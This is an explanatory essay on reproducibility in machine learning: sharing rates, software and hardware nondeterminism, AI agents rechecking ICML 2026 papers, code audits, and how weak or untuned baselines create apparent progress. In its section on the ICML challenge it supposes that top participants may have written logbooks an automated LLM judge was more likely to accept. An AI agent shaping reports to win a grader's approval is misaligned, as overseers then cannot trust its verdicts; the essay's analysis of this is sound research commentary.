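Coakley and colleagues, who include Gundersen, used the two rates from the 22 papers to estimate how the whole field has changed. They had a language model read all 56,800 papers published at five leading AI conferences from 2014 to 2024 and note, among other things, whether each paper shared code and used open data. About 92% were empirical. For each year they then calculated

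estimated rate = 0.86 × (share with open code and data) + 0.33 × (share with open data only)

In 2014, 11% of the empirical papers shared both code and data, and 57% shared only data. Applying reproduction rates of 86% and 33% to these groups gives an estimated 28% of papers that could be reproduced (0.86 × 11 + 0.33 × 57). In 2024 the shares were 64% and 27%, which gives 64%. The estimated increase comes entirely from more sharing, because the calculation uses the same reproduction rates for both years.

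The measurement of sharing seems sound. People checked 160 random papers by hand and found that the model was right about open code in 93% of them and about open data in 94%. But the model only looked for a mention of a link, not whether the link worked. The conversion from sharing to reproducibility is much less certain, since it rests on seven papers with code and 15 without. A standard 95% confidence interval is 49% to 97% for six successes out of seven, and 15% to 58% for five out of 15. The next table shows the same formula with other defensible inputs.

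| Assumption | 2014 | 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| As published (86% and 33%) | 28% | 64% |
| Full successes only (71% and 7%) | 12% | 48% |
| Both rates at the bottom of their intervals | 14% | 35% |
| Both rates at the top of their intervals | 44% | 78% |
| As published, without the private-data papers | 42% | 70% |

The last row in effect counts papers with private data as failures. Coakley and his co-authors write that they excluded these papers, whose reproducibility nobody can estimate, but they left them out of the successes and kept them in the total. These papers made up 32% of the total in 2014 and 9% in 2024. Removing them from the total as well shrinks the rise from 36 percentage points to 28.

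The increase in every row is nearly guaranteed, because sharing went up and each row applies the same two rates to both years. The main weakness is the assumption that those rates stayed constant. The 22 papers dated from 2012 to 2016 and had a median of 1,666 citations, so they were hardly typical even then. When few people shared code, those who did may have been unusually careful. Now that most people share code, sharing it is probably a weaker sign of care, which would make the 2024 figure too high.

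There is little outside evidence on the 86%. *CORE-Bench* (2024) counts reports from the 2022 Machine Learning Reproducibility Challenge, in which volunteers pick published papers and try to reproduce them. Of 28 attempts on papers with both code and data, 10 succeeded only partly. If the other 18 succeeded fully, the full-success rate is 64%, close to the 71% among Gundersen's seven. However, Gundersen and co-authors cite a study that tried to reproduce eight language-processing papers with open code and data and succeeded with only a quarter. Coakley and his co-authors call their own estimate highly uncertain, and I agree. It supports the claim that reproducing papers has become easier since 2014, but I would not quote 64% as the share of papers that outsiders can reproduce.

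### Missing code and missing details

Unreleased code or data is still the more prominent obstacle, according to *Position* (2026), a paper on making results verifiable when nobody can enforce reproducibility. Authors gave Collberg and Proebsting mostly mundane reasons for not sharing code, such as that three disks had crashed at once, the only student who could operate the system had left, or the code was too messy to show anyone. One researcher had stopped sharing because his group spent more time helping outsiders than doing research. Authors at companies often could not release code their employer owned.

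Authors who share code often share only the part that defines the new method. Five of the papers that Gundersen's team tried came with the method's code but not the code for the experiments. The security researchers found repositories without the scripts that prepare the data, or with whole files missing. Without the preprocessing code, outsiders may train on different data. Without the evaluation code, they may compute a different score under the same name. MCRec's code, for example, uses an unusual formula for NDCG. Without the tuning code, they can't tell how many settings the authors tried for each method.

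Papers rarely include all the details needed to reproduce their results. Raff's failures came mostly from unclear notation, missing steps, or a small unreported setting that had a large effect. Some papers gave a loss function without its gradient, which training uses to adjust each weight, and Raff could not reproduce their results with the gradient he derived himself. In the 2024 replication study, 12 of the 22 papers described the implementation ambiguously. Four did not describe how the data had been split, and the team reproduced none of those.

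Gundersen and his co-authors conclude that good documentation of the data matters more than good documentation of the code, as long as the code is available. It is plausible that data documentation matters, but their evidence that code documentation matters less is weak. They could only identify badly documented code in papers that shared code, and they reproduced nearly all of those papers anyway.

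### Changing software and unpredictable hardware

Published code can stop working, or give different results without warning, as the software around it changes. GRU4Rec's official code, for example, relies on a framework that has been abandoned. *Zero-Interaction Security* (2019) used another team's data and the same machine learning program, Weka, but could not match the published results. Its researchers suspected that different versions of Weka had different default settings. A paper that reports using "the default settings" is incomplete unless it also gives the version number. By Coakley's count, only a small minority of papers gave one in the early years.

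Hardware can change a result even when the software is identical. Computers store most numbers with a fixed number of digits and round after each addition, so the order of adding can change the total. Suppose a machine that keeps three significant digits adds 1,000, 4 and 4. If it starts from the left, it rounds 1,004 to 1,000, then adds the other 4 and rounds to 1,000 again. If it adds the two 4s first, it gets 1,008, which rounds to 1,010.

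Real machines keep more digits, so the errors are much smaller. But a graphics processor splits a long sum among many units and may combine their partial sums in the order they finish, which varies from run to run. Training repeats such sums an enormous number of times, and each step starts from the weights the previous step produced. Two runs can therefore drift apart even with the same random seed. Programmers can often force a fixed order, but this usually slows the program.

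### Private data and expensive experiments

Good documentation does not help if outsiders can't get the data. According to the slides on the security papers, 269 of the 744 provided no data. Only 27 of those cited sensitive data as the reason, and the other 242 gave no reason. Some secrecy is legitimate, as with medical records, and Coakley and his co-authors accept that the field neither can nor should reach 100% open data.

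Cost is harder to measure because it often shows up as a lack of time. Gundersen's team reached its 40-hour limit on 12 of the 22 papers before finishing all the experiments. One of the 12 introduced XGBoost, a popular program for making predictions with decision trees. The team had the paper's code and data, completed two of the four experiments and confirmed both. The security team capped training at 10 hours, although some authors recommended months. Raff had access to computing clusters but never reproduced a paper that needed one. He did not know whether this was because authors gave too little detail about how they had set up their clusters or because good software for clusters was lacking. His survey ended in 2017, and large experiments have become far more expensive since.

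### Results that depend on someone else's model

Many researchers now run experiments on commercial language models that they can use only through the provider's service. They can share their own code and data but not the model, which is the most important part. In *Reflections on the Reproducibility of Commercial LLM Performance in Empirical Software Engineering*, Angermeir, Amougou and colleagues (2025) examined 85 papers from two 2024 software engineering conferences and found that 69 used OpenAI's models. Only 18 of those 69 seemed to come with complete materials, and only five of the 18 were complete enough to run.

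The team ran each of the five several times and checked whether the published score fell within the range expected to contain 95% of the team's own results. It could not fully reproduce any of them, although all five had passed every earlier hurdle. Only two seemed partly reproducible. Five papers are too few for a general rate, and the other 13 had already failed because of missing files, before the model could affect the outcome.

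The reason such a result changes is difficult to find, because language models can give different answers to the same question and providers also update them. OpenAI promises that a "pinned" version, which the user requests by its exact date, will not change in ways that affect its answers. Angermeir and co-authors point out that nobody has shown how well this holds in practice. *Large Language Models for Software Engineering* (Siddiq, Islam-Gomes and colleagues, 2025) examined 640 papers in this area and added a separate category for model problems, because an older list of obstacles in scientific software did not cover undocumented prompts or models that change over time.

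Once a provider withdraws a model, nobody outside the company can rerun experiments that used it. Researchers can avoid this by also testing a model with downloadable weights, since anyone can keep a copy of the exact version they used.

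## What have mass checks by AI agents found?

In the summer of 2026, AI agents tried to reproduce more than 2,000 papers from one conference. They confirmed at least one claim in about half of the papers and fully reproduced about one in eight. Agents that checked the same conference's most highly rated papers got worse results, and an audit of 100 papers from another conference found the code behind every result in only 8%. Agents have made checking much faster. The survey of machine learning in security took eight person-years for 744 papers, while the 2026 challenge took 19 days. But agents also make mistakes, and most of the headline figures don't separate the agents' failures from problems in the papers.

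### How an agent checks a paper

In these checks, an AI agent is a language model connected to a computer. It reads files, runs commands and uses the output to choose its next step until it finishes or gives up.

The agent works from a list of the paper's claims and checks each one separately. The list might say, for example, that a classifier scores 0.843 on a standard dataset, that it beats an older method by two points on another, and that it trains in half the time. The agent looks for the code, data and trained models, installs the required software, and does a small test run to check that everything works. Then it runs the full experiment, usually on rented graphics processors, and compares its result with the published one. Hugging Face's *Reproducing ICML 2026*, a guide written for agents, gives 0.841 against a reported 0.843 as an example of a successful reproduction, since a gap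 that small is within the noise.

If the authors released no code, the guide tells the agent to write the program itself from the paper, which makes the check a reimplementation. The agent keeps a logbook with one page per claim. Software records each command, its output and its running time. The agent uploads its scripts and results with the logbook, so anyone who doubts a verdict can see what it ran.

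### The ICML 2026 challenge

The guide belongs to a challenge run by Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, and alphaXiv, a site for discussing research papers. The challenge covered the papers accepted by the 2026 International Conference on Machine Learning (ICML), one of the field's largest conferences. It ran from 15 July to 2 August, according to Hugging Face's *ICML 2026 Agent Repro*. Participants picked a paper, had their agent check it and published the logbook. An automated judge gave a verdict on each claim.

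Abid reports the totals for Hugging Face in *What We Learned by Reproducing 2,200 papers from ICML*. The 1,221 participants published 6,816 logbooks on 2,226 papers. The judge found at least one verified claim in 51% of the papers and at least one falsified or contested claim in 23%. In all, 266 papers (12%) were fully reproduced. Different teams got conflicting results for 242 papers. Many of the remaining cases were inconclusive because code or data was missing or because the agents tested only at a small scale.

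The 51% is not an estimate of how many ICML papers are sound, because participants chose their own papers and had good reason to prefer ones that were easy to check. The other 49% are not necessarily wrong.

The challenge's total of 35,908 claims probably counts a claim again each time another team checked it. The total works out to 16 claims per paper examined but only 5.3 for each of the 6,816 logbooks, and the logbooks of the two leading participants covered five or six claims each.

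### Points for confirming, refuting and toy runs

Hugging Face gave 2 points for fully reproducing or fully falsifying a claim. A toy-scale reproduction, which uses only part of the data or a much weaker model, earned 1 point, and anything else earned nothing. A participant who fully reproduced three of a paper's five claims, fully falsified one and reproduced the last at toy scale would get 9 points out of 10.

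The scoring rewarded definite answers, because an agent got no points for correctly reporting that the evidence was inconclusive. Agents got equal points for confirming and refuting a paper, which seems sensible because it gave them no reason to side with the paper.

An unnamed commenter, replying to a post by the runner-up, ProCreations, recounted the scores from the public records. The numbers for the two leaders were:

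| Participant | Logbooks | Verified claims | Falsified | Toy scale | Inconclusive | Points |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ai-sherpa | 363 | 1,770 | 160 | 3 | 8 | 3,863 |
| ProCreations | 352 | 1,614 | 267 | 43 | 18 | 3,805 |

Each leader published almost 19 logbooks a day, so a person can't have examined many of them closely. The leaders also got far more confirmations than the overall results would suggest. The judge verified 91% of the claims that ai-sherpa tested, although nearly half of all the papers in the challenge had no verified claim. The leaders may have chosen easier papers, run better agents, or written logbooks that the judge was more likely to accept.

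The rules for a full reproduction were fairly generous. Many papers use commercial language models that cost money to query. If such a model was not itself the paper's contribution, an agent could replace it with a similar open one, document the swap and still get full credit. This was practical and avoids the problem of withdrawn models, but it changes the conditions of the experiment, so the check becomes a replication. When the results differ, nobody can tell whether the original was wrong or the new model behaves differently.

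Some very small tests had almost nothing to do with the papers they were meant to check. JIghomena, in *ICML 2026 Open Reproduction Challenge*, checked a paper on how language models process very long texts by giving a small commercial model ten maths problems, twice each. The model solved 30% of them. JIghomena used the same test for a paper on splitting the work of running a language model between a cloud server and a local device, and the model solved 70%. Neither score is evidence about either paper, and the gap between them shows that ten problems are too few to measure much. JIghomena estimated that these tests would earn one point for each of several claims, but this was not the judge's verdict.

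### Two verdicts on the same claim

The commenter on ProCreations' post found 405 claims in 240 papers that the judge had marked as verified in one logbook and falsified in another. Abid similarly counted 242 papers with conflicting results. Of ProCreations' 267 falsified claims, 142 (53%) were identical to claims marked as verified for another participant.

One of these conflicts was about a mathematical corollary that covers values of a parameter, α, up to and including 2/3. ProCreations' agent tested exactly 2/3 at 60 network widths and found that a point where the network should settle, according to the theory, was a local maximum, which is unstable. The judge marked the claim as falsified. Another participant's agent tested 0.1, 0.25, 0.4 and 0.5 at three widths. It also saw a mismatch at 0.66 but put it down to slow convergence, and the judge marked the claim as verified.

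The commenter argues that neither verdict was a random error, because the judge graded each logbook on the evidence in it. This seems right, so a verdict reflects the quality of one attempt more than the truth of the claim. The endpoint test was clearly the better experiment, because successes elsewhere can't prove a general mathematical claim, but a single counterexample inside the stated range refutes it.

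One language model, GLM-5.2, judged every logbook in the commenter's count. This made the verdicts comparable, but any systematic weakness in the judge affected all of them. For example, if GLM-5.2 tended to accept a confident write-up of a thin experiment, sending three more agents to the same paper would not have corrected that. The agents may also not have been very independent of each other, since two agents built on the same language model could easily misread a paper in the same way.

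### Errors that held up, and some that did not

The challenge did find real mistakes. Abid lists a flawed theorem about robustness and a paper whose code trained the model with a different loss function from the one its theory analysed. In another case, padding tokens distorted the score. These are filler added to short texts so that all the texts in a batch have the same length. Some counterexamples appeared only late in a run, so short experiments had missed them. When participants contacted authors, several confirmed the findings and began making corrections.

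The 2019 recommender study found the same kinds of errors by checking code by hand. Peer reviewers mostly read only the paper, so they would have had trouble finding the loss function or padding problem.

But human reviewers found that some of the claimed falsifications were wrong. Abid concludes that people still have to check an agent's assumptions, a system's behaviour over long runs, and results that depend on a judgement of quality. The organisers also had people verify the prize winners instead of relying on points. They froze all verdicts at the deadline, so the public board presumably still shows some falsifications that people have since overturned. The figure of 23% of papers with a falsified or contested claim comes from the automated judge and probably includes some of these overturned falsifications.

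### SAI's check of the ICML talks

SAI, a company co-founded by Chenhao Tan of the University of Chicago, used its own agents to try to reproduce all 168 papers selected for oral presentation at ICML 2026, the top 0.7% of 23,918 submissions. It published its results in July 2026. According to 机器之心's *OpenAI研究员：我们都不读论文了* ("OpenAI researcher: we no longer read papers", 2026), SAI completed reproductions of 105 papers. The agents reproduced more than 40% of the claims in 34 of these papers, and more than 80% in only eight.

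The agents reproduced 28% to 30% of the median paper's claims, whether SAI included every paper or only those with at least three or at least five testable claims. Experiments that the agents never ran, stopped early or could not fit on their hardware count as failures here. Excluding them raises the median to between 42% and 50%.

Suppose a paper has ten claims. An agent reproduces three, gets different results for four and never runs the experiments for the other three because they need too many processors. The paper scores 30% if the unrun experiments count as failures and 43% (three out of seven) if they are left out. The 30% is roughly the share of claims that an outsider with ordinary resources can confirm, while the 43% is closer to how often the claims hold up when tested.

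Many experiments were not run because of their cost. SAI estimated the price of fully rerunning each paper at Google Cloud's public rates. The median was about $8,900, but 17 of the 105 papers would cost more than $100,000 each, and the most expensive would cost nearly $2.2 million. Four papers also depended on models that their providers had since withdrawn.

机器之心 also describes two papers whose released files contradicted or did not support the text. One paper's main selling point was that its method trains only 0.77% of a base model's parameters, but in the released model the figure was 6.31%, about eight times as high. The other paper had a table of reliability scores from a judge model, but the released code included neither the judge model nor a script to produce the table. More computing power would not fix either problem, and an agent can find both by comparing the released files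 with the paper's text.

机器之心 reports that only 104 of the 168 orals had public code, one fewer than the number of reproductions, but does not explain the difference. It makes the fair point that papers without code in effect escaped the check, so SAI's results may favour authors who shared none.

The press made the results sound worse than they were. 程 (2026) wrote in the QbitAI article *AI倒查论文100年！99.2%的顶刊都有问题* that 58 of 92 papers could no longer be reproduced. The 92 are the papers with at least five testable claims, and the 58 are those that didn't pass the 40% mark, so a paper with 39% of its claims confirmed would be among the 58. 程 also notes that a failed reproduction is very different from fraud, and that missing files and broken software libraries caused many of the failures.

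SAI also has an interest in the outcome. 程 calls it a research-review company, and a company that offers AI reviews benefits if ordinary peer review seems to let bad papers through. Tan's academic work also depends on AI being useful to science. His team's projects include Agent4Science, a social network where AI agents share and criticise research, according to the UChicago Data Science Institute. In SAI's favour, it published the higher median as well as the lower one, which a company that only wanted to alarm people would have had no reason to do.

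### Comparing the paper with its code

Agents can check papers more cheaply by examining the code without rerunning the full experiments. In *Evaluating the evidence trace of NeurIPS 2025 contributions with agentic code auditing*, Iversen, Nasri and colleagues built AuditOwl to do this. For each result in a paper, AuditOwl looks for the code that would produce it and checks whether that code does what the paper describes. A separate pass then tries to refute each problem found, to remove false alarms. For about half of its findings, the agent also writes a small program that demonstrates the problem.

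The team applied AuditOwl to 100 randomly chosen empirical papers from NeurIPS 2025, which avoids the selection bias of the retests of suspect subfields and of the ICML challenge. The system could retrieve code for 87 of them. In those, it found 609 discrepancies, with a median of seven per paper, and rated 388 of them as high or medium severity. Most were missing code or mismatches between the paper's description and the code, but some were ordinary bugs or serious methodological problems. Only 8% of the papers came with code for every result that the system traced.

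AuditOwl's 8% measures only whether a paper's code is there. A paper could fail this test because the script for one minor figure is missing, even though all its main results are correct. This 8% is easily confused with two similar percentages for reproduced results. SAI's agents reproduced more than 80% of the claims in eight of 105 papers, and the security survey got matching results for 8% of its 744 papers.

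Eleven machine learning researchers rated 120 of the findings, from 30 papers. They judged two (1.7%) incorrect and 10% either incorrect or trivial. This is probably the best evidence that most of the problems AI audits report are real. With only two errors in the sample, the true rate of incorrect findings could plausibly be as high as 6%. The raters also saw only the problems that AuditOwl reported, so their ratings don't show how many it missed, or how often it failed to find code that did exist, which would make the 8% too low.

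A late-2025 tool based on the language model GPT-5 checked papers for objective errors, such as a wrong equation or a gap in a proof. According to 程, it flagged an average of 4.7 errors per paper and at least one in 99.2% of papers. Most of the flagged errors were small. In 30.8% of NeurIPS papers and 23.8% of papers from ICLR, another large conference, the tool flagged an error that could affect how readers interpret the results.

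About 83% of the tool's flags were correct, and it missed about 40% of real errors. If those rates hold throughout, about 3.9 of the 4.7 flags per paper are correct, and the average paper has about 6.5 errors. The average number of flags per NeurIPS paper rose from 3.8 in 2021 to 5.9 in 2025. Researchers may have become more careless, or papers may have become longer, with more equations in which to make mistakes. An error such as a wrong sign in a printed formula does not mean that the experiment fails to reproduce.

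*ReproRepo* (Li, Wei and colleagues, 2026) tests such audits without hiring experts for each paper. It uses problems that people have reported publicly on GitHub, the site where most researchers publish their code. Many of these reports come from people who tried to reproduce a result and got stuck. ReproRepo takes the reports from 1,149 recent machine learning projects and checks whether an agent finds the same problems. Li and colleagues point out that earlier benchmarks needed a lot of manual work to build and grade, so this one should be much easier to extend. However, the reports cover only problems that somebody noticed and wrote down, so an agent that finds a genuine but unreported problem could appear to have raised a false alarm.

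### How often do agents get it wrong?

Benchmarks on published research suggest that AI agents are quite good at reproducing data analyses. Kohler, Zollikofer and colleagues (2026) had agents rewrite the analysis code of social science papers. The three best agents got a coefficient with the same sign as the original over 85% of the time, and an estimate within the 95% confidence interval over 70% of the time. These results date from April 2026, and newer models have come out since.

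The software around the model also made a large difference. GPT-5.4 did better in a program called OpenCode than in OpenAI's own Codex, mainly because it processed far more text there, which cost more and took longer. The human reproducers also succeeded more often when they spent longer, so a cheap agent's failure to reproduce a paper is weak evidence against the paper.

K-Dense, a company that promotes the use of AI for reproducing research, cites a 2026 study by Alizadeh and colleagues in which Anthropic's Claude Code agent reproduced 93% of individual analysis tasks but only 78% of whole papers. The rate for whole papers is lower because a paper usually contains several tasks, and it doesn't count as reproduced if any of them fails.

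Errors on individual claims also compound in the mass checks. Suppose an agent confirms a true claim 93% of the time, and its mistakes are independent. It would confirm all five claims of a flawless paper only 70% of the time (0.93⁵ ≈ 0.70). At 60% per claim, it would do so only 8% of the time. That happens to be about the share of papers in which SAI's agents reproduced more than 80% of claims. For a paper with five claims, passing that mark requires reproducing all five.

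The agents' mistakes probably don't explain all of SAI's results, though. An agent with a 60% success rate would still confirm 60% of a flawless paper's claims on average, about twice SAI's median. But training a large model from incomplete code is much harder than repeating a statistical analysis, so the agents' true success rate on ICML papers could be lower than 60%. The best test would be to run the same agents on papers whose results other people have already confirmed and count how many they wrongly fail.

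The share of claims reproduced also depends on how the agent divides a paper's claims into targets. *Replicating ML Papers with Agents* tested a procedure in which an agent sets these targets itself and may finish only when its files contain evidence for them. In 12 runs on four papers, the agent matched all 158 of its targets. But across runs on the same paper, it divided the claims differently, and some runs came closer to the published numbers than others.

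If a paper's headline claim fails and its four minor claims succeed, it scores 80%. If another agent splits the headline claim into six, one for each dataset, and all six fail, the same paper scores 40%. Detailed grading schemes reduce this problem but take a lot of work. *PaperBench* (Starace, Jaffe and colleagues, 2025), a test of whether agents can replicate ICML papers from scratch, divides 20 papers into 8,316 separately graded tasks, or about 416 per paper. By comparison, logbooks in the ICML challenge have about five claims each.

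Agents mostly run into the same obstacles as people. Rick Stevens, a computer scientist, uses long-running agents to reproduce papers from US Department of Energy laboratories. He found that papers with open code, public data and modest computing needs are much easier to reproduce, according to OpenAI's summary of his talk.

The main limit of these checks is that they test a paper's claims as stated, and better agents would not change that. In its guide, Hugging Face asks agents to reproduce a paper's major claims but does not ask them to retune the baselines. An agent could therefore reproduce every number in a paper whose claimed improvement depends on an untuned baseline.

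## How do weak baselines and unequal tuning create apparent progress?

A researcher who tries fifty settings for a new method and one for an old method will usually get a higher score from the new method, even if the two are equally good. Later researchers then treat the new method as the one to beat, or copy the old method's low score into their own tables, so one careless comparison can mislead a subfield for years.

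### The best of fifty tries

Suppose the scores of randomly chosen settings follow a normal distribution with a mean of 70 and a standard deviation of 1 point. A researcher who tries one setting can expect a score of 70, while one who tries 50 and keeps the best can expect about 72.25. A paper that tries 50 settings for its own method and only one for its baseline would therefore report an average gain of about 2.25 points, even if the two methods were identical.

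To get this number, let F(x) be the probability that a single try scores x or less. If the tries are independent, all n of them score x or less with probability F(x)ⁿ, so the best one does too. *A Boo(n) for Evaluating Architecture Performance* (2018) derives the expected best score from this, with f as the probability density of a single try:

E[best of n] = ∫ x · n · f(x) · F(x)ⁿ⁻¹ dx

For a bell curve, the formula gives these values:

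| Number of tries | 1 | 2 | 5 | 10 | 25 | 50 | 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Expected best, in standard deviations above the mean | 0 | 0.56 | 1.16 | 1.54 | 1.97 | 2.25 | 2.51 |

The first few tuning tries matter most. In the example, a baseline that gets 25 tries against the new method's 50 loses less than 0.3 points, so a somewhat unequal budget does little harm. Most of the harm comes from hardly tuning the baseline at all.

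The gain also grows with the spread of the scores. If the standard deviation is 3 points instead of 1, the best of fifty tries beats the average by about 6.75 points, so skipping tuning does the most harm to methods that are sensitive to their settings. Real scores don't follow a bell curve exactly, because accuracy has a ceiling and some settings fail completely. Part of the gain is also luck with the random seed, which won't carry over to the test set. The rest is a real improvement from tuning, which researchers wrongly credit to the method.

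Tries are also hard to count because people usually develop a method by running it, looking at the validation score and changing something. Each round is a try, even if the paper mentions only a small search at the end. The baseline doesn't go through these rounds in that project.

### When the winner depends on the budget

Dodge, Gururangan and colleagues (2019), in *Show Your Work*, proposed that researchers report the expected best validation score for every tuning budget up to the one they used. This needs no new experiments, because a random search already supplies the scores. If a search tried B settings and v₁ to v_B are the scores in rising order, the estimate for a budget of n tries is

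E[best of n] ≈ Σ vᵢ × [(i/B)ⁿ − ((i−1)/B)ⁿ]

The bracketed term is the probability that vᵢ is the highest of n scores drawn at random from the B scores, with repeats allowed. With n = 1, every score has the same weight, so the estimate is the average. As n grows, the weight shifts toward the highest scores.

Suppose researchers try four settings for each of two methods. Method A scores 70, 71, 72 and 73, and method B scores 60, 65, 70 and 77. If they had tried only two settings per method, picked at random with repeats allowed, the probabilities of each score being the best, from lowest to highest, would be 1/16, 3/16, 5/16 and 7/16. The expected best score would then be 72.1 for A and 71.5 for B.

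| Budget | Method A | Method B |
|---|---|---|
| 1 try | 71.5 | 68.0 |
| 2 tries | 72.1 | 71.5 |
| 3 tries | 72.4 | 73.3 |
| 4 tries | 72.6 | 74.5 |

The curves cross between two and three tries, so A is the better choice for someone who has time for only one or two, and B is better for someone with more computing time. A paper that reports only that B beats A omits this condition.

Dodge and co-authors found that the number of hyperparameter settings tried can change which model looks better. They tried 50 random settings each for logistic regression (a simple linear classifier) and a convolutional neural network on the task of sorting sentences into five grades from very negative to very positive. Below about 10 tries, logistic regression had the higher expected accuracy. Above that, the neural network did, though its best accuracy was only 40.5%, against 39.8% for logistic regression.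 Comparing the models at an equal number of tries also ignores a 25-fold difference in training time, since the neural network took 39 seconds per try on a graphics processor and logistic regression took 1.56 seconds on an ordinary one.

The same method can be used to estimate how much tuning went into an old result. For SciTail, a test of whether one sentence follows from another, the simple word-overlap baseline needed about 2 tries to match its published score, while the paper's proposed model needed about 20. These estimates are rough because the original authors had not reported how they tuned the models, and they depend on the search ranges that Dodge's team chose. In a random sample of 50 papers from a 2018 language-processing conference, 74% gave at least some of the best settings, but only 10% gave the number of tries and 8% the ranges searched.

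Tang, Lee and colleagues (2020) proved in *Showing Your Work Doesn't Always Work* that this estimate is too low on average, because drawing with repeats sometimes misses the top scores. In one of their simulations, it ranked the wrong model first. They proposed an unbiased version that draws without repeats. Dodge, Gururangan and colleagues (2021) replied in *Expected Validation Performance and Estimation of a Random Variable's Maximum* that the unbiased version varies more from sample to sample and picked the wrong model more often in their own test, so they still recommend the original. Either version is far better than reporting only the best score without the tuning budget.

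Even when each method gets the same number of tuning attempts, a comparison can still be unfair because researchers choose which settings to search. In *Hyperparameter Optimization Is Deceiving Us, and How to Stop It*, Cooper, Lu and colleagues (2021) repeated a well-known comparison of optimizers, the rules by which training adjusts a network's weights. When they tuned only the learning rate, the optimizer Adam did worse than simpler ones on a standard set of small photos. When they also tuned epsilon, a constant that people often leave at its default, Adam did just as well. Confidence intervals supported both conclusions. Repeated runs measure how much the score varies at the chosen settings, but not how the methods would perform at other settings.

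### Five years of progress on film ratings

A clear case of a neglected baseline comes from rating prediction, the task of guessing how many stars a user will give a film. Researchers score predictions by root mean square error (RMSE), roughly the typical error in stars. On the MovieLens 10M dataset, papers at good conferences reported steady progress from 2013 to 2018, with all the new methods clearly beating older matrix factorisation methods. In *On the Difficulty of Evaluating Baselines*, Rendle, Zhang and Koren (2019) reran the older methods.

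| Method | RMSE in earlier papers | RMSE when rerun |
|---|---|---|
| Matrix factorisation, standard training | 0.8030 and 0.8256 | 0.7720 |
| Matrix factorisation, Bayesian training (2008) | 0.8197 | 0.7633 |
| Best newer method (MRMA, 2017) | 0.7634 | not rerun |
| Bayesian version with dates and viewing history | none | 0.7485 |

The 2008 method had looked like one of the worst on the benchmark, but it tied with the best. Adding two ideas from 2008 and 2009 to it improved on the best newer score by 0.0149, nearly as much as the 0.0181 difference between the new methods of 2013 and 2017. The extended model was given the list of films each user had rated in the test set, though not the ratings. A stricter version did slightly worse, according to the paper's appendix. The tie in the second row doesn't depend on this information.

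The two earlier scores in the first row belong to essentially the same method under two names, yet they differ by 0.0226, more than the new methods gained in four years. That difference was a warning sign, but nobody seems to have followed it up.

These papers had followed the usual advice by searching over hyperparameters, reporting standard deviations and using public data. One reported a standard deviation of 0.0004 for the Bayesian baseline, but when the baseline was rerun, its score changed by more than a hundred times that. Rendle and his co-authors suspect that searches often cover the wrong ranges, and that people inexperienced with a method miss steps its regular users consider too obvious to write down, such as shuffling the data.

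They contrast this with the Netflix Prize, a contest that ran until 2009 and rewarded the first team to cut the RMSE of Netflix's own system by 10%. A 2007 paper reported an RMSE of 0.9094 for basic matrix factorisation on the contest's leaderboard data, and other teams later reached 0.8985 with the same basic method. That is a large gain by the contest's standards, since the leading team needed a year to go from 0.8712 to 0.8616. Contestants didn't care whether a good score came from an old idea or a new one, but academic reviewers do, so a paper reporting that a ten-year-old method works well after careful tuning is hard to publish.

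This explanation is persuasive, but far more people worked on the Netflix contest than on MovieLens 10M, and that alone might have produced well-tuned baselines. Rendle and his co-authors admit that the newer MovieLens methods might also improve with more tuning. In that case, the true ranking is still unknown after the five years of papers.

### Everyone a winner

Shehzad and Jannach (2023), in *Everyone's a Winner! On Hyperparameter Tuning of Recommendation Models*, examined how tuning was described in 21 papers on top-n recommendation from the 2022 proceedings of five conferences. Only two papers reported the search ranges and final settings of all models on all datasets. Six did not describe how the baselines were tuned, and four gave one set of baseline values for several datasets. Ten shared working code, but none of it included the baselines or the tuning. *A Worrying Reproducibility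 Study of Intent-Aware Recommendation Models* found the same gap two years later.

Authors who don't describe their tuning may still have done it. Shehzad and Jannach tested how much tuning could matter by running seven neural recommenders on three datasets, once with arbitrary settings from the usual ranges and once after 10 to 50 rounds of tuning. The table gives the NDCG at 10.

| Dataset | Best tuned neural model | Worst tuned neural model | Best untuned neural model | Most popular items | EASE^R |
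|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MovieLens 1M | 0.300 | 0.100 | 0.071 | 0.162 | 0.343 |
| Amazon Digital Music | 0.056 | 0.008 | 0.003 | 0.013 | 0.086 |
| Epinions | 0.149 | 0.031 | 0.015 | 0.045 | 0.164 |

On every dataset, the worst of the tuned models beat all the untuned ones. Researchers could therefore have presented any of the seven models as a new state of the art by tuning it and leaving its six recent rivals untuned. The linear model EASE^R, which has only one hyperparameter that matters, beat all seven.

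The untuned models did so badly here that recommending the most popular items to everybody beat them by a factor of two or more. Published baselines are probably seldom this bad, since even copied default settings usually suited some earlier dataset. A reviewer who asked for a popularity baseline would also have caught the problem. The experiment is therefore better evidence of how large an error readers can't rule out than of how large the error usually is.

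### How a weak baseline spreads

Once a weak comparison is published, other researchers build on it. Suppose method A would score 75 with proper tuning, but the inventors of method B run A untuned, get 68, and report that B scores 70. The inventors of method C reasonably take B as the state of the art, tune B well, and beat it with 72. Reviewers ask the inventors of D to compare it with recent work, so D has to beat B and C, and it scores 74. All three papers report an advance, and the comparisons for C and D are fair, but A is still the best method. *Are We Really Making Much Progress?* lists this among the causes of its results, noting that a new neural method that beats older neural methods may still lose to a simple method if the older ones never beat it either.

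Copying baseline scores from earlier work can create the same false impression of progress faster. *TabZilla*, a large benchmark of methods for tabular data, came with precomputed results so that others would not have to rerun everything. *Unreflected Use of Tabular Data Repositories Can Undermine Research Quality* (2025) found that on 36 datasets the stored results severely understated the performance of XGBoost and simple neural networks, especially the networks. Later studies that relied on the stored results repeated the error.

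Ritzert (2026), in *A Living Leaderboard for Graph Machine Learning*, tried to measure how common outdated baselines are. He used a language model to extract 27,723 results from 885 papers on graph learning, which makes predictions about networks of connected items. In 67.1% of the papers he analysed, at least one score was significantly worse than a score another paper had already published for the same method. In 38.5% of cases, using the better score would have closed at least half the gap between that method and the best known result. The rates were lower on a family of datasets with a public leaderboard, where authors can easily look up good scores.

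The 67.1% probably overstates carelessness, because it compares each score with the best published one, which is high partly by luck. If 25 groups run a method equally well, the top result still lies about two standard deviations above the average. Ritzert's significance test removes some of these cases, but it counts any difference when neither paper gives a standard deviation. His pipeline may also mix results from slightly different experimental setups. Still, luck is unlikely to close half the gap to the record so often.

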